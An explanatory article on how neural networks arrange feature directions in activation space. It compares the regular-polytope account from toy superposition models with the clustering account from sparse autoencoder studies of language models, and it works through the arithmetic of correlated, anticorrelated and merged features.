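# How learned features are arranged in activation space: clusters of related features or separate vertices of a polytope

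## Features as directions, and what the two accounts predict

Feature geometry is the study of how a neural network arranges the properties it represents. Each layer of the network outputs a list of numbers called an activation vector. A list of m numbers can be treated as an arrow in a space of m dimensions, called the activation space. Much of the research on the internals of neural networks is based on the hypothesis that a property of the input, such as "this text is in Arabic", corresponds to one direction in that space, and that the network adds an arrow in that direction to the activation vector when the property is present. Such a property is called a feature, and its direction is called a feature direction.

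Researchers disagree about how these directions are arranged. One view, based on small networks trained on artificial data, is that they spread apart like the corners of a regular solid. The other, based on language models, is that directions for related features lie close together in groups.

The hypothesis itself is simple to write down. If feature i has the value fᵢ (zero when the feature is absent) and the direction wᵢ, the activation vector is

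h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Only this last step has to be linear. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) stress that features are almost certainly complicated, nonlinear functions of the input. They admit that nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature, and they do not require features to be understandable to people, since a network that predicts protein structure may well represent some chemical regularity that no chemist has noticed. A property that people can name is also not one of a network's features if the network has no direction for it.

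### More features than dimensions

A space of m dimensions can hold only m directions at right angles to one another, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with m. In superposition, a network uses these extra directions to represent more features than it has dimensions, so some of the feature directions overlap.

Overlap has a price, which appears when a later layer needs the value of one feature back. The simplest way to get it is to take the dot product of h with that feature's own direction, that is, to multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, split the result into two parts:

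readout of feature i = ‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ, with the sum over every j other than i

The first part is the signal, the feature's own value times the squared length of its direction. The sum is the interference. Feature j adds nothing to the interference if its direction is at right angles to wᵢ or if the feature is absent from this input. The small networks on which most of the theory rests then add a constant (the bias) to the readout and apply a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged.

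In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the case of three features in two dimensions. The feature directions have length 1 and are 120° apart, so the dot product of any two is −1/2, and the features take values of zero or more. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, the three readouts are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. The ReLU turns these into 1, 0 and 0, which recovers the input exactly. If the first two features are both active with value 1, the readouts are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so the ReLU recovers the right two features at half their true strength. If all three are equally active, their directions cancel and the activation vector is zero, so no decoder can distinguish this input from one with no active features.

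Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how rarely each feature is active, called its sparsity. Suppose each of the three is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others. Two or more would then coincide on about 3 inputs in 10,000, whereas a network that gave two features a dimension each and dropped the third would miss the third on 1 input in 100. Many properties of text are at least this rare (Elhage and colleagues note, for example, that most words do not refer to Martin Luther King).

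Three directions in a plane cannot overlap less than they do in the triangle. Shi and colleagues quote a general bound: among d directions in m dimensions, at least one pair has a cosine with an absolute value of at least √((d − m)/(m(d − 1))). For d = 3 and m = 2, the bound is 1/2, which the triangle attains. Every overlap in the triangle is also negative, which matters as much as the size because the ReLU can remove only negative interference.

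Superposition concerns the directions of features, and single neurons are a poor guide to it. If two features each have their own neuron, rotating both directions together by 45° makes both neurons respond to both features, but the directions stay at right angles, so the features still don't interfere with each other. Prieto and colleagues therefore define features as being in superposition when each feature's direction overlaps with at least one other and some decoder can still recover every feature's value to within a stated error.

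### Latents as estimates of features

Researchers choose the features in a small artificial network and can read their directions off the weights, but they have no list of a language model's features and have to estimate them, usually with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes the version that many later SAEs modify. Its encoder subtracts a constant vector from an activation vector, multiplies the result by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a ReLU. The output is one number for each of the autoencoder's units, which are called latents. Each latent also has a direction of length 1 in activation space, and the collection of these directions is called the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's number, adds up the results and adds the constant vector back. Training adjusts all the weights to make this sum match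 the original activation vector, with a penalty proportional to the total of the latents' numbers so that most of them are zero on any one input.

The training procedure does not check whether each latent corresponds to one feature. It rewards accurate reconstruction with few active latents, and a dictionary can do well at that while splitting one feature among several latents or covering several features with one. The researcher also sets the number of latents in advance. For a single layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 latents, and at most one of these sizes can match the number of features in the network. In a January 2024 update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, its series of interpretability reports, Anthropic described many latents that people could interpret but no clear evidence that they were the "true features". In 2026,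 Shi and colleagues found that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. Angles measured in an SAE dictionary are therefore angles between latents, which may differ from the angles between features.

### Two predictions about one table

The two accounts disagree about the cosine similarities between feature directions. The cosine similarity of two directions is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. For d features, these values form a d × d table that fully describes how the directions are arranged relative to one another, apart from their lengths.

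The polytope account assumes that interference between features is noise. If interference only does harm, the best table of dot products between different features has zeros wherever possible and negative numbers elsewhere, since a ReLU can remove negative interference. Feature directions then end up as the vertices of regular polytopes, as they did in the toy network of Elhage and colleagues when the features were independent. A polytope generalizes polygons and polyhedra to any number of dimensions, and it is regular when, loosely, all its corners and faces are alike. This arrangement does not depend on what the features mean, so sorting the table's rows by topic should reveal no new pattern.

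*Polytope* has two other senses in this literature. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the shape whose corners are the vectors of a category's members. This shape need not be regular. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), polytopes are regions of the input space, and a ReLU network acts as a single linear function within each region.

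On the cluster account, sorting the rows by topic should produce blocks of high values along the diagonal, one for each group of related features. Bricken and colleagues proposed this account in 2023, after they found that similar latents had small angles between them. Clustering is not necessarily wasteful, because interference can be useful when features are correlated, that is, active together more often than chance would predict. Suppose two directions each have a squared length of 0.6 and their dot product is 0.4. When both features are active with value 1, each reads out as 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, which is correct because the overlap supplies the missing 0.4. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference. When only one feature is active, however, it reads 0.6 instead of 1, and the other reads 0.4 instead of 0 unless a negative bias and the ReLU suppress it.

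"Related" features can be similar in meaning, active on the same inputs, or similar in their effect on what the network does next. Features related in one of these ways may not be related in the others. For example, "Monday" and "Tuesday" are close in meaning and often appear in the same paragraph, but no single word is both. Their features will therefore be correlated if an experiment treats each paragraph as one input, but mutually exclusive if it treats each word as one.

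### What chance alone would give

A cosine of 0.1 has to be judged against the cosines between random directions. The squared components of a vector of length 1 add up to 1, so in m dimensions the average squared component is 1/m. The cosine between that vector and a fixed direction is the vector's component along that direction. Cosines between random directions average zero, so their standard deviation is 1/√m. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (2013) gives the exact distribution, which is very nearly a bell curve for large m. For m = 2,304, a realistic width for a small language model, the standard deviation is 1/48, or about 0.02, and fewer than 3 pairs in 1,000 fall outside ±0.0625.

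Small cosines are weak evidence for the polytope account, because their typical size is nearly the same whether directions are carefully spread out or not arranged at all. The bound that Shi and colleagues quote also sets a minimum for the root-mean-square cosine. For 16,384 directions in 2,304 dimensions, the most even spread possible has a value of about 0.019, compared with 0.021 for directions drawn at random. Supporting the account requires finer evidence, such as exact angles that recur or an excess of negative cosines. High cosines among related features are much easier to recognize, because chance almost never produces them.

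*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) measures 4,516 directions, each for an intersection on a map, in a space of 1,600 dimensions. Their mean absolute cosine is .073, compared with .020 for random directions, but this baseline can mislead. Most of the excess could come from the directions occupying a small part of the space, with no grouping by meaning, because 244 dimensions hold 90% of their variance and random directions confined to 244 dimensions would have a mean absolute cosine of about .05. The similarity between nearest neighbours is harder to explain this way. On average, a direction has a cosine of .668 with its nearest neighbour, while the closest of 4,515 random directions would reach only about .09 in the full space, or about .23 in 244 dimensions.

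### Groups that are themselves spread apart

The two accounts are compatible, since in those measurements the typical pair of directions is close to a right angle while nearly every direction has a close neighbour. If each of the triangle's three directions is replaced with a bundle of related ones, all within 10° of the bundle's centre, then any two directions in the same bundle have a cosine of at least 0.94, while any two in different bundles are between 100° and 140° apart and have a negative cosine. The table of cosines then has the blocks of the cluster account, and the bundles are arranged as single features are in the polytope account. Elhage and colleagues found a small case of this in 2022, in a network that arranged three correlated pairs of features around a hexagon with the partners side by side.

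Such an arrangement is easy to miss because very few pairs of latents are in the same group. If a dictionary has 16,000 latents in 1,000 groups of 16, each latent shares its group with 15 of the 15,999 others, which is fewer than one in a thousand. Pairs from different groups would therefore make up almost all of a histogram of the cosines, but a study that reports only each latent's nearest neighbours would leave them out almost entirely.

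The directions of two related features can be arranged in three ways. They may be at right angles, so that neither feature affects the other's readout, though the pair takes up two full dimensions. They may be close but distinct. At a cosine of 0.8, one feature at full strength adds 0.8 to the other's readout, but the difference between the two unit vectors still has a length of 0.63, and a later layer can read along that difference to tell the features apart. Or the directions may merge, which is called collapse. The network then keeps a single direction for the pair, and later layers cannot recover which feature was active.

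A sparse autoencoder can make it hard to tell whether a network represents two features in similar directions or has merged them into one. A small dictionary may use one latent for two features that the network represents separately, which looks the same as a latent for a merged pair. A larger dictionary may separate them, but it may also split a single feature into several latents with similar directions, which would look like a cluster of related features.

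## Independent features in a small network: regular polytopes

The polytope account comes from a network small enough to inspect completely. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues trained it on artificial lists of n feature values. Each value is zero with probability S (the sparsity) and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, all equally likely. The values are independent of one another. The network compresses the list into a layer of m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and then rebuilds it:

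h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x is the list of feature values, column i of the matrix W is the feature direction wᵢ, and b contains one bias per feature. The entry of WᵀW in row i and column j is the dot product wᵢ · wⱼ, so WᵀWx is the list of readouts from the previous section, signal plus interference. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss

L = Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², added up over the inputs

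where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature i counts. Neither the data nor the loss refers to angles.

The network had two dimensions for five features of unequal importance, and how many it kept depended on how sparse they were. When the features were almost always active, the network gave the two most important ones directions at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it kept four features, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon.

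### The loss when one feature is active

Suppose that only feature i is active, with value 1, so the activation vector is wᵢ. The readout of feature i is then ‖wᵢ‖² + bᵢ before the ReLU, and it should be 1. The readout of any other feature j is wᵢ · wⱼ + bⱼ, and it should be 0. Adding up the squared errors over every choice of i gives

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ Σⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ + bⱼ)², with j different from i

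Elhage and colleagues call the first part feature benefit, since it shrinks when the network gives a feature a direction of the right length. The second part is interference. When the biases are zero and only one feature is active, negative interference adds nothing to the loss, because the ReLU removes it.

The same network without the ReLU has the loss

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ Σⱼ Iⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

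in which negative and positive overlaps cost the same. Take two equally important features (I = 1) and one dimension. Dropping one feature costs 1. Opposite directions of length 1 cost 2, and shrinking them to a squared length of 1/2, the best choice, brings the cost down to 1 again. Superposition can't beat simply dropping a feature here, and the same holds for any number of features in a linear network. With the ReLU, the opposite pair costs 0.

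Inputs with several active features complicate this. Elhage and colleagues split the full loss by the number of active features:

L = SⁿL₀ + Sⁿ⁻¹(1 − S)L₁ + Sⁿ⁻²(1 − S)²L₂ + …

L₀ penalizes only positive biases, L₁ is the loss just derived (averaged over values from 0 to 1), and L₂ covers inputs with two active features. As S approaches 1, the first two terms dominate.

### Spacing points on a sphere

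If the network represents a fixed number of features, each with a direction of length 1, and all importances are 1 and all biases are 0, then the feature benefit is constant. The network can then reduce L₁ only by reducing the sum of ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ)² over all pairs. The directions end at points on a sphere, and this sum is an energy that is high when points are close together. Elhage and colleagues recognized minimizing this energy as a version of the Thomson problem, J. J. Thomson's 1904 question of how electric charges that repel one another arrange themselves on a sphere. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) mentions it alongside Tammes's problem of finding the greatest angular separation between points on a sphere, which came from the study of pollen grains.

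Unlike Thomson's charges, which repel each other at any distance, two feature directions stop repelling once they are 90° apart. Three directions in a plane therefore have zero energy as an equilateral triangle, but also as an opposite pair with the third direction at right angles to both. Which arrangement is better depends on the error for inputs with two active features. For unit directions without biases, the squared errors averaged over feature values and added over the three possible pairs come to 3/8 for the triangle and 1/3 for the other arrangement. If active features always had the value 1, the totals would be 3/2 and 2, and the triangle would be better. The best shape therefore depends on how the feature values are distributed, even with only three features.

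When all three features in the triangle are equally active, the activation vector is the same as when none are. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, point out that no two inputs share an activation vector if at most two of the three features can be active at once.

### Why opposite pairs are so common

In m dimensions, at most 2m nonzero vectors can avoid having a positive dot product between any two of them. To see why, pick one of the vectors, v, and remove from each of the others its component along v. If u and t are two of the others, their dot product after the removal is

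u · t − (u · v)(t · v)/‖v‖²

Both u · v and t · v are zero or negative, so their product is zero or positive, and subtracting it can't make the result positive. The reduced vectors therefore satisfy the same condition in m − 1 dimensions. At most one of them is zero, because only a vector pointing opposite to v becomes zero, and two such vectors would have a positive dot product with each other. Each added dimension therefore allows at most two more vectors, and one dimension allows two, so m dimensions allow at most 2m. Reaching 2m requires m opposite pairs at right angles to one another.

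Opposite pairs, which Elhage and colleagues call antipodal, are the densest arrangement that avoids positive interference. A triangle also avoids it but fits only 1.5 features per dimension, compared with 2 for pairs. With more than 2m features in m dimensions, some positive interference is unavoidable.

The pentagon represents five features in two dimensions. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart and have a cosine of 0.309, while the others are 144° apart and have a cosine of −0.809. If the directions have length 1, there is no bias, and one feature is active at full strength, the readouts are 1, 0.309 twice and −0.809 twice. The ReLU removes the negative pair but leaves two false readings of 0.309. A negative bias can remove those too, but it also lowers the true reading, so the directions have to be longer to compensate. With a squared length of 1.447 and a bias of −0.447, the reading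 at full strength is exactly 1 and the false readings are 0. But a feature with value 0.5 then reads as 0.28, and one below 0.309 reads as 0. Elhage and colleagues found a milder version of this trade-off in trained pentagons, whose biases were slightly negative and whose corners did not lie on the unit circle. The triangle needs no bias, because the cosine between any two of its directions is −0.5.

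The bias matters more as the number of features grows, even if the directions are spread as evenly as possible. Ivanitskiy and colleagues study equiangular tight frames, which are sets of unit vectors that reach the minimum overlap given in the previous section and have the same absolute cosine between every pair. They prove that if such a set has more than m + 1 vectors, at most one vector has mostly positive or mostly negative dot products with the rest. The ReLU alone would then leave much of the interference in place. They also prove that, for features that are either 0 or 1, a suitable small negative bias lets the decoder identify exactly which features are active in any input with up to roughly √m active features.

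### What fraction of a dimension a feature has

To find out which arrangements training produces, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with n = 400 features and m = 30 dimensions at many levels of sparsity, giving all features in a network the same importance and sparsity. They first estimated how many features each network represented by summing the squared lengths of the feature directions, since a represented feature's direction has length close to 1 and a dropped feature's has length close to 0. Dividing 30 by this sum gives the number of dimensions per represented feature. As sparsity rose, this number fell in steps rather than smoothly, staying near 1 and then, over a wide range of sparsity, near 1/2. At 1/2, the network represents about 60 features in opposite pairs.

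An average can conceal a mixture of shapes, so Elhage and colleagues also defined a dimensionality for each feature:

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ rescaled to length 1 and the sum includes j = i. For directions of length 1, Dᵢ is 1 divided by the sum of the squared cosines, counting the feature's cosine of 1 with itself. A feature at right angles to all others has Dᵢ = 1. For an opposite pair, Dᵢ = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. For the triangle it is 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. For the pentagon the squared cosines are 0.095 twice and 0.655 twice, which gives 1/2.5 = 2/5.

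In the trained networks the values of Dᵢ clustered at a few fractions, each of which matched a particular shape:

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Cosines between different features | Dᵢ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | −0.333 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | −0.5 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 0.309 and −0.809 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | both signs | 3/8 |

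Dropped features formed another cluster at 0. The square antiprism is a cube with its top face turned by 45°. It solves Thomson's problem for eight charges, and Elhage and colleagues took its appearance in place of the cube as a sign that the analogy was good. It is not strictly regular, since it has both square and triangular faces, but all its corners are alike.

The fraction alone does not identify the shape. For example, if three features form a triangle and two more lie in the same plane at right angles to each other, all five have Dᵢ = 2/5, just as in the pentagon. This holds however the pair is rotated relative to the triangle. Elhage and colleagues therefore also drew graphs of some of the networks, with a node for each feature and an edge between any two features whose directions were not at right angles.

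Dᵢ also doesn't measure how well the network recovers a feature. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) calls the same quantity capacity and points out that it is the squared correlation between a feature's value and its readout before the bias and the ReLU. For an opposite pair, Dᵢ is always 1/2, however rarely the features are active. But with the ReLU, recovery becomes nearly perfect as the features become rarer, as Shi and colleagues show for features that are either 0 or 1.

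### Large shapes made of small ones

The solution to Thomson's problem for five charges is the triangular bipyramid, a triangle around the equator with one point at each pole. If its five features shared three dimensions equally, each would have Dᵢ = 3/5. Elhage and colleagues instead found values of 2/3 and 1/2, because the bipyramid consists of a triangle and an opposite pair perpendicular to the triangle's plane. Geometers call such a combination of shapes in perpendicular subspaces a tegum product. The solution for six charges, the octahedron, splits into three pairs, and the solution for seven splits into a pentagon and a pair.

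This may be why shapes from three-dimensional geometry appear in a network with 30 dimensions. The full arrangement can be a product of many small shapes, each occupying its own one, two or three dimensions. Features in different shapes do not interfere with each other, so the analysis of single active features is more relevant than it first appears. If 60 features are each active on 5% of inputs, about three are active at a time, and only about 15% of inputs have exactly one active feature. But if the features are arranged in pairs, each can interfere only with its partner, which is active on 5% of inputs.

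Scherlis and colleagues proved that the capacities of all features sum to at most m, and worked out what W must look like when the sum equals m. A short version of the argument uses the matrix F = WWᵀ, which sums the contributions of all the feature directions. Suppose these directions span the whole space, so that F has an inverse.

1. The definition of dimensionality can be rewritten as Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / (wᵢᵀFwᵢ).
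2. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives ‖wᵢ‖⁴ ≤ (wᵢᵀFwᵢ)(wᵢᵀF⁻¹wᵢ), so Dᵢ is at most wᵢᵀF⁻¹wᵢ.
3. Added over all features, these upper limits come to exactly m.
4. The total of the Dᵢ can reach m only if every feature meets its limit, which happens only when F stretches wᵢ without turning it: Fwᵢ = λwᵢ for some number λ.

Since F is symmetric, directions with different values of λ are at right angles, so the features fall into groups that lie in perpendicular subspaces. Within a group, the directions form a tight frame, which means that the sum of their squared components along a unit vector is the same for every unit vector in the subspace.

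Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, checked the premise in 3,200 training runs of the same network. They used 1,024 equally important features, between 16 and 512 dimensions, and 50 levels of sparsity from 0 to 0.99. The dimensionalities added up to about m throughout, but fell slightly short at high sparsity, where a few features were spread over several groups.

This explains the right angles between shapes of different kinds, but not why the shapes are small or regular. Thirty unit-length opposite pairs at right angles all have λ = 2, so under the theorem they form one group of 60 features. Ivanov and colleagues also note that being a tight frame determines the shape only for simplexes (the pair, the triangle, the tetrahedron and their counterparts in higher dimensions). The evidence for the other shapes comes from what Elhage and colleagues observed in their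 trained networks.

### When one feature is rarer than the others

Real features are unlikely to be equally common, so Elhage and colleagues varied how often one feature was active. They began with a regular pentagon, in which each of five features was active on 5% of inputs. The other four directions moved away from the feature when it became more common and closer to it when it became rarer. The pentagon kept bending until the feature was about 2.5 times as rare as the rest. The best solution then switched abruptly to two pairs of opposite directions, with the rare feature dropped. The total dimensionality is 2 in both the regular pentagon, with five features at 2/5 each, and the two pairs, with four features at 1/2 each.

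The switch is abrupt because the pentagon and the two pairs are separate solutions, each with its own loss, and the two loss curves cross at that point. Gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that trains the network, does not easily move the network from one solution to the other. Many runs ended in the worse shape, so Elhage and colleagues trained each network several times and kept the run with the lowest loss. An observed shape may therefore reflect the starting point of training as well as the data.

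Similar jumps occur with just two features in one dimension. The network can keep either feature and drop the other, or store both as an opposite pair. Elhage and colleagues varied the sparsity and the relative importance of the second feature, training ten networks for each combination, and found sharp boundaries between these outcomes. If each feature is either 0 or 1 and is active with probability p, dropping one and always reading it as 0 gives an expected squared error of p. The opposite pair produces errors only when both features are active, giving an expected squared error of 2p², so it is better whenever p is below 1/2.

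Even in this small network, independent features do not always spread apart. Shi and colleagues mention a calculation that Tom McGrath published as a comment on the 2022 report. In that calculation, which leaves out the network's bias, the best solution can give two features nearly the same direction, with weights close to 1/√2, when both are important and frequently active.

### How much depends on the ReLU and the loss

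Scherlis and colleagues changed the task. Their network has to compute a weighted sum of squares, y = Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ², using fewer squaring units than there are features. The features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The expected loss is

(k − 1) Σᵢ (‖wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)², with j different from i

where k is the average of xᵢ⁴, a measure of how heavily a feature's variation is concentrated in rare large values. The two parts again reward representing features and penalize interference, but the penalty no longer depends on the sign of the overlap. Features share dimensions only if k is above 3. For features that are usually zero and otherwise uniform around zero, k is 9/(5p), so sharing requires p below 0.6.

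In this network the features that shared dimensions formed one large, less orderly block instead of many small polytopes. The loss depends only on each feature's capacity and the length of its direction, so a pentagon and an irregular arrangement with the same values have the same loss. A large block also suits the task because the network can divide the block's capacity among features in any proportions, provided that squared length is proportional to capacity, which is true of the best solution anyway. Small blocks allow more freedom in the lengths, but the capacities in each have to add up to a whole number. Scherlis and colleagues suggest that the freedom to choose lengths matters more in the network of Elhage and colleagues, where capacities stayed near 1/2 over a large range of sparsity and importance.

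Opposite pairs are the most robust shape. Prieto and colleagues found them in a ReLU network trained on correlated features when the layer had at least six dimensions. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reproduces the pair exactly and the overall pattern of sparsity and superposition statistically, but leaves out shapes made of more than two features.

Elhage and colleagues were cautious about the regular polytopes, writing that the structure seemed in some ways "too elegant to be true" and that there was a good chance it was at least partly peculiar to their toy model. Results from related networks support this caution. Ivanitskiy and colleagues describe an analysis of a network whose decoder has its own matrix instead of reusing W. With many features, the overlaps between encoder and decoder directions are small and average zero, which is consistent with both an equiangular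 tight frame and directions drawn at random.

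## Correlated features in the same network: apart, side by side or merged

The regular polytopes formed when features were active independently of one another. Real features are rarely independent. For example, a photograph that shows fur is more likely than most to show ears. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained the same network, with the same loss, on features they had grouped into sets.

The features in a correlated set are all zero with probability S. Otherwise they are all active, each with a value drawn independently between 0 and 1. The idea comes from an imagined image classifier with one bundle of features for animals (fur, ears, eyes) and another for buildings (corners, windows, doors). In an anticorrelated set, the features are also all zero with probability S, but otherwise only one randomly chosen feature is active, with a value between 0 and 1. Below, p = 1 − S is the probability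 that a set is active.

### An order of preference

Elhage and colleagues describe an order of preference for how networks arrange correlated features, depending on capacity. If there are enough dimensions, training gives correlated features directions at right angles to each other. If there are not, it places them side by side, and if capacity is even more limited, it merges them into one direction. Anticorrelated features end up opposite each other.

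Most of the evidence comes from networks with two dimensions. When the features came in two pairs, partners were at right angles if they were correlated and pointed in opposite directions if they were anticorrelated. With three correlated pairs, the six directions formed a hexagon with partners next to each other, which does not happen with six independent features. Some of these runs merged a pair instead. Elhage and colleagues count that as a failure of optimization in this case, because keeping the pair separate was the better solution.

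Storing two features in opposite directions causes errors only when both are active, and anticorrelated features are never active together. Four features can therefore fit in two dimensions without error if they form two anticorrelated pairs, with each pair in opposite directions and the two pairs at right angles. Storing a correlated pair in opposite directions would cause errors every time both features were active.

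### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case in which correlated features have to share space is two features, a and b, in one dimension. Both have importance 1, and each is active on a tenth of inputs (p = 0.1). The network can keep a and drop b, store the two in opposite directions, or store both in the same direction. Three averages are enough to compare these options. When both features are active, a² averages 1/3, while (a − b)² and the square of the smaller value each average 1/6.

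Suppose first that a and b are always active together.

- **Keeping one.** The network recovers a exactly, and the readout of b is just its bias. The best bias is the mean of b, which is p/2 = 0.05. The expected squared error is then the variance of b, p/3 − p²/4 = 0.031.
- **Opposite directions.** With directions 1 and −1, the activation is a − b. After the ReLU, the larger feature reads as the difference between the two and the smaller one reads as 0, so each is too low by the smaller value. The two squared errors add up to 1/3 on average, which gives p/3 = 0.033 over all inputs.
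- **Merging.** With the direction 1/√2 for both, the activation is (a + b)/√2 and both features read as (a + b)/2. Each is off by half the difference. The squared errors add up to (a − b)²/2, or 1/12 on average, which gives p/12 = 0.008.

If a and b are instead independent, keeping only one gives the same loss as before. Opposite directions cause errors only on the 1% of inputs where both features are active, so the loss falls to p²/3 = 0.003. Merging is much worse than before, with a loss of 0.031. Most of this comes from the 18% of inputs where exactly one feature is active. The network divides that feature's value equally between the two, which gives an average squared error of 1/6. The few inputs where both are active add the rest.

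| Arrangement | Always active together | Independent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep one, drop the other | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| Opposite directions | 0.033 | 0.003 |
| Merge | 0.008 | 0.031 |

These figures assume opposite directions of length 1. A squared length of 1.5 would lower the correlated pair's loss from 0.033 to 0.029, still far above the loss from merging.

For cases between the two extremes, let r be both the share of a's activations in which b is also active and the share of b's activations in which a is active. Opposite directions then give a loss of rp/3, and merging gives a loss of rp/12 + (1 − r)p/3. Merging has the lower loss when r exceeds 4/7, or about 57%. Merging has a lower loss than keeping only one feature whenever r is greater than p, which holds for any positive correlation.

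For independent features, r equals p, so merging also gives a lower loss than opposite directions if the features are active on more than 4/7 of inputs. The loss from merging is then the same as from keeping one feature with the best bias, but lower than from keeping one without a bias. This fits the calculation by Tom McGrath mentioned earlier, which leaves out the bias. In his comment on the work of Elhage and colleagues, McGrath adds that the switch from opposite to merged directions appears abrupt.

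The same averages explain the right angles in the run with two correlated pairs. If partners are at right angles and each feature lies opposite a member of the other pair, the network recovers a single active pair exactly. Errors occur only when both pairs are active, and their expected total is 2p²/3, or 0.007 at p = 0.1. Merging each pair into its own dimension gives an expected error of p/6, or 0.017, while placing partners opposite each other gives 2p/3, or 0.067. The advantage of right angles depends on the pairs rarely being active together, so once p exceeds 1/4, merging gives a lower error even here.

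### What merging loses

Merging keeps the sum of two features and discards their difference. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method of compressing data, would do the same. PCA finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Keeping the first m of these directions, called principal components, gives the smallest squared error possible for a linear compression to m dimensions. That error equals the variance of the discarded components. *Toy Models of Superposition* describes the network without its ReLU as essentially performing PCA. *The Persian Rug* (2024), an analytical study of the same kind of network, credits a 2018 paper by Plaut with directly relating the linear network's best solutions to PCA.

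For the pair that is always active together, the first principal component is (a + b)/√2, with a variance of 0.053 at p = 0.1. The second is (a − b)/√2, with a variance of 0.008, which is the merging error shown in the table.

If features a and b are merged, the activation is the same when a is 0.9 and b is 0.1 as when both are 0.5, so later layers can recover their sum but not how much of it came from a.

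The sum is still as sparse as the features themselves. When p is 0.1, a + b is zero on 90% of inputs, so the network can store the merged pair in superposition with other features, as it would a single rare feature. Elhage and colleagues point out that this combined variable also affects the loss more than either feature alone.

### From a hexagon to merged pairs

To see such mixtures, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two dimensions on three correlated pairs and varied how often each pair was active. The pairs merged one after another as they became more common:

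| Probability that a pair is active (approximate) | Outcome |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 0.05 | No pair merged; the directions form a hexagon |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | One pair merged |
| 0.15 to 0.2 | Two pairs merged |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | All three pairs merged |
| Above 0.5 | The solution closest to PCA |

All of these networks had the same number of features and dimensions, and the two features in each pair were always active together. Sparsity alone determined whether a pair was represented by two directions or one.

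Comparing the two ends of this sequence shows why. One is a regular hexagon whose directions have a squared length of 2/3, and the other is a triangle of three merged pairs whose directions have a squared length of 1/2. Neither has a bias. Partners in the hexagon are 60° apart, so their dot product is 1/3. If only one pair is active, with values a and b, the hexagon's output for a is 2a/3 + b/3, which is off by a third of the difference between a and b. The output for b is off by the same amount, and the larger of the two also causes a false output of that size for its neighbour from the next pair. The squared errors add up to (a − b)²/3, compared with (a − b)²/2 for the merged pair, because the hexagon preserves part of the difference between a and b.

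If a and b are equal, the hexagon has no error, because each partner adds the missing third of the other's value. This is the constructive interference described at the start, and it works here because partners are never active alone.

But the triangle has the smaller error when two pairs are active at once. If all four features have the value 1, the two outermost directions in the hexagon are opposite and cancel, so those two features read as 0 and the other two as 1, for a total squared error of 2. In the triangle, all four read as 1/2, for a total of 1. At p = 0.05, inputs with one active pair are about 19 times as common as inputs with two or three, so the hexagon's advantage with one pair matters more. At p = 0.5, inputs with two or three active pairs are more common than inputs with one. This arithmetic covers only two of the possible shapes and does not predict the exact thresholds,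 but it gives the right order, with the hexagon at low p and the triangle at high p.

Prieto and colleagues attribute the merging at the PCA end to the variances of the principal components. The sums of the three pairs all have the same large variance, so a two-dimensional network cannot hold even these three components and has no room for the differences between partners. PCA therefore puts the two partners in each pair on the same point. This result depends on the artificial data, and the richer correlations in real text may not produce it.

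Elhage and colleagues conclude that PCA and superposition are complementary strategies. Greater correlation favours PCA, greater sparsity favours superposition, and features that are both sparse and correlated can lead to a mixture. They did not work out exactly where the boundaries lie. For a researcher looking at a trained network, the experiment means that a single direction for two related properties may reflect how common they are as much as how closely they are related. (A small dictionary can also make two separate features look merged.)

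### Right angles within a set

The right angles found with two pairs also appeared when Elhage and colleagues trained a larger network, with ten dimensions, on two sets of ten correlated features. The ten directions within each set were nearly perpendicular to one another, forming what the researchers call a local almost-orthogonal basis for the entire space. Although the network stored twenty features in ten dimensions, an input that activated only one set produced very little interference.

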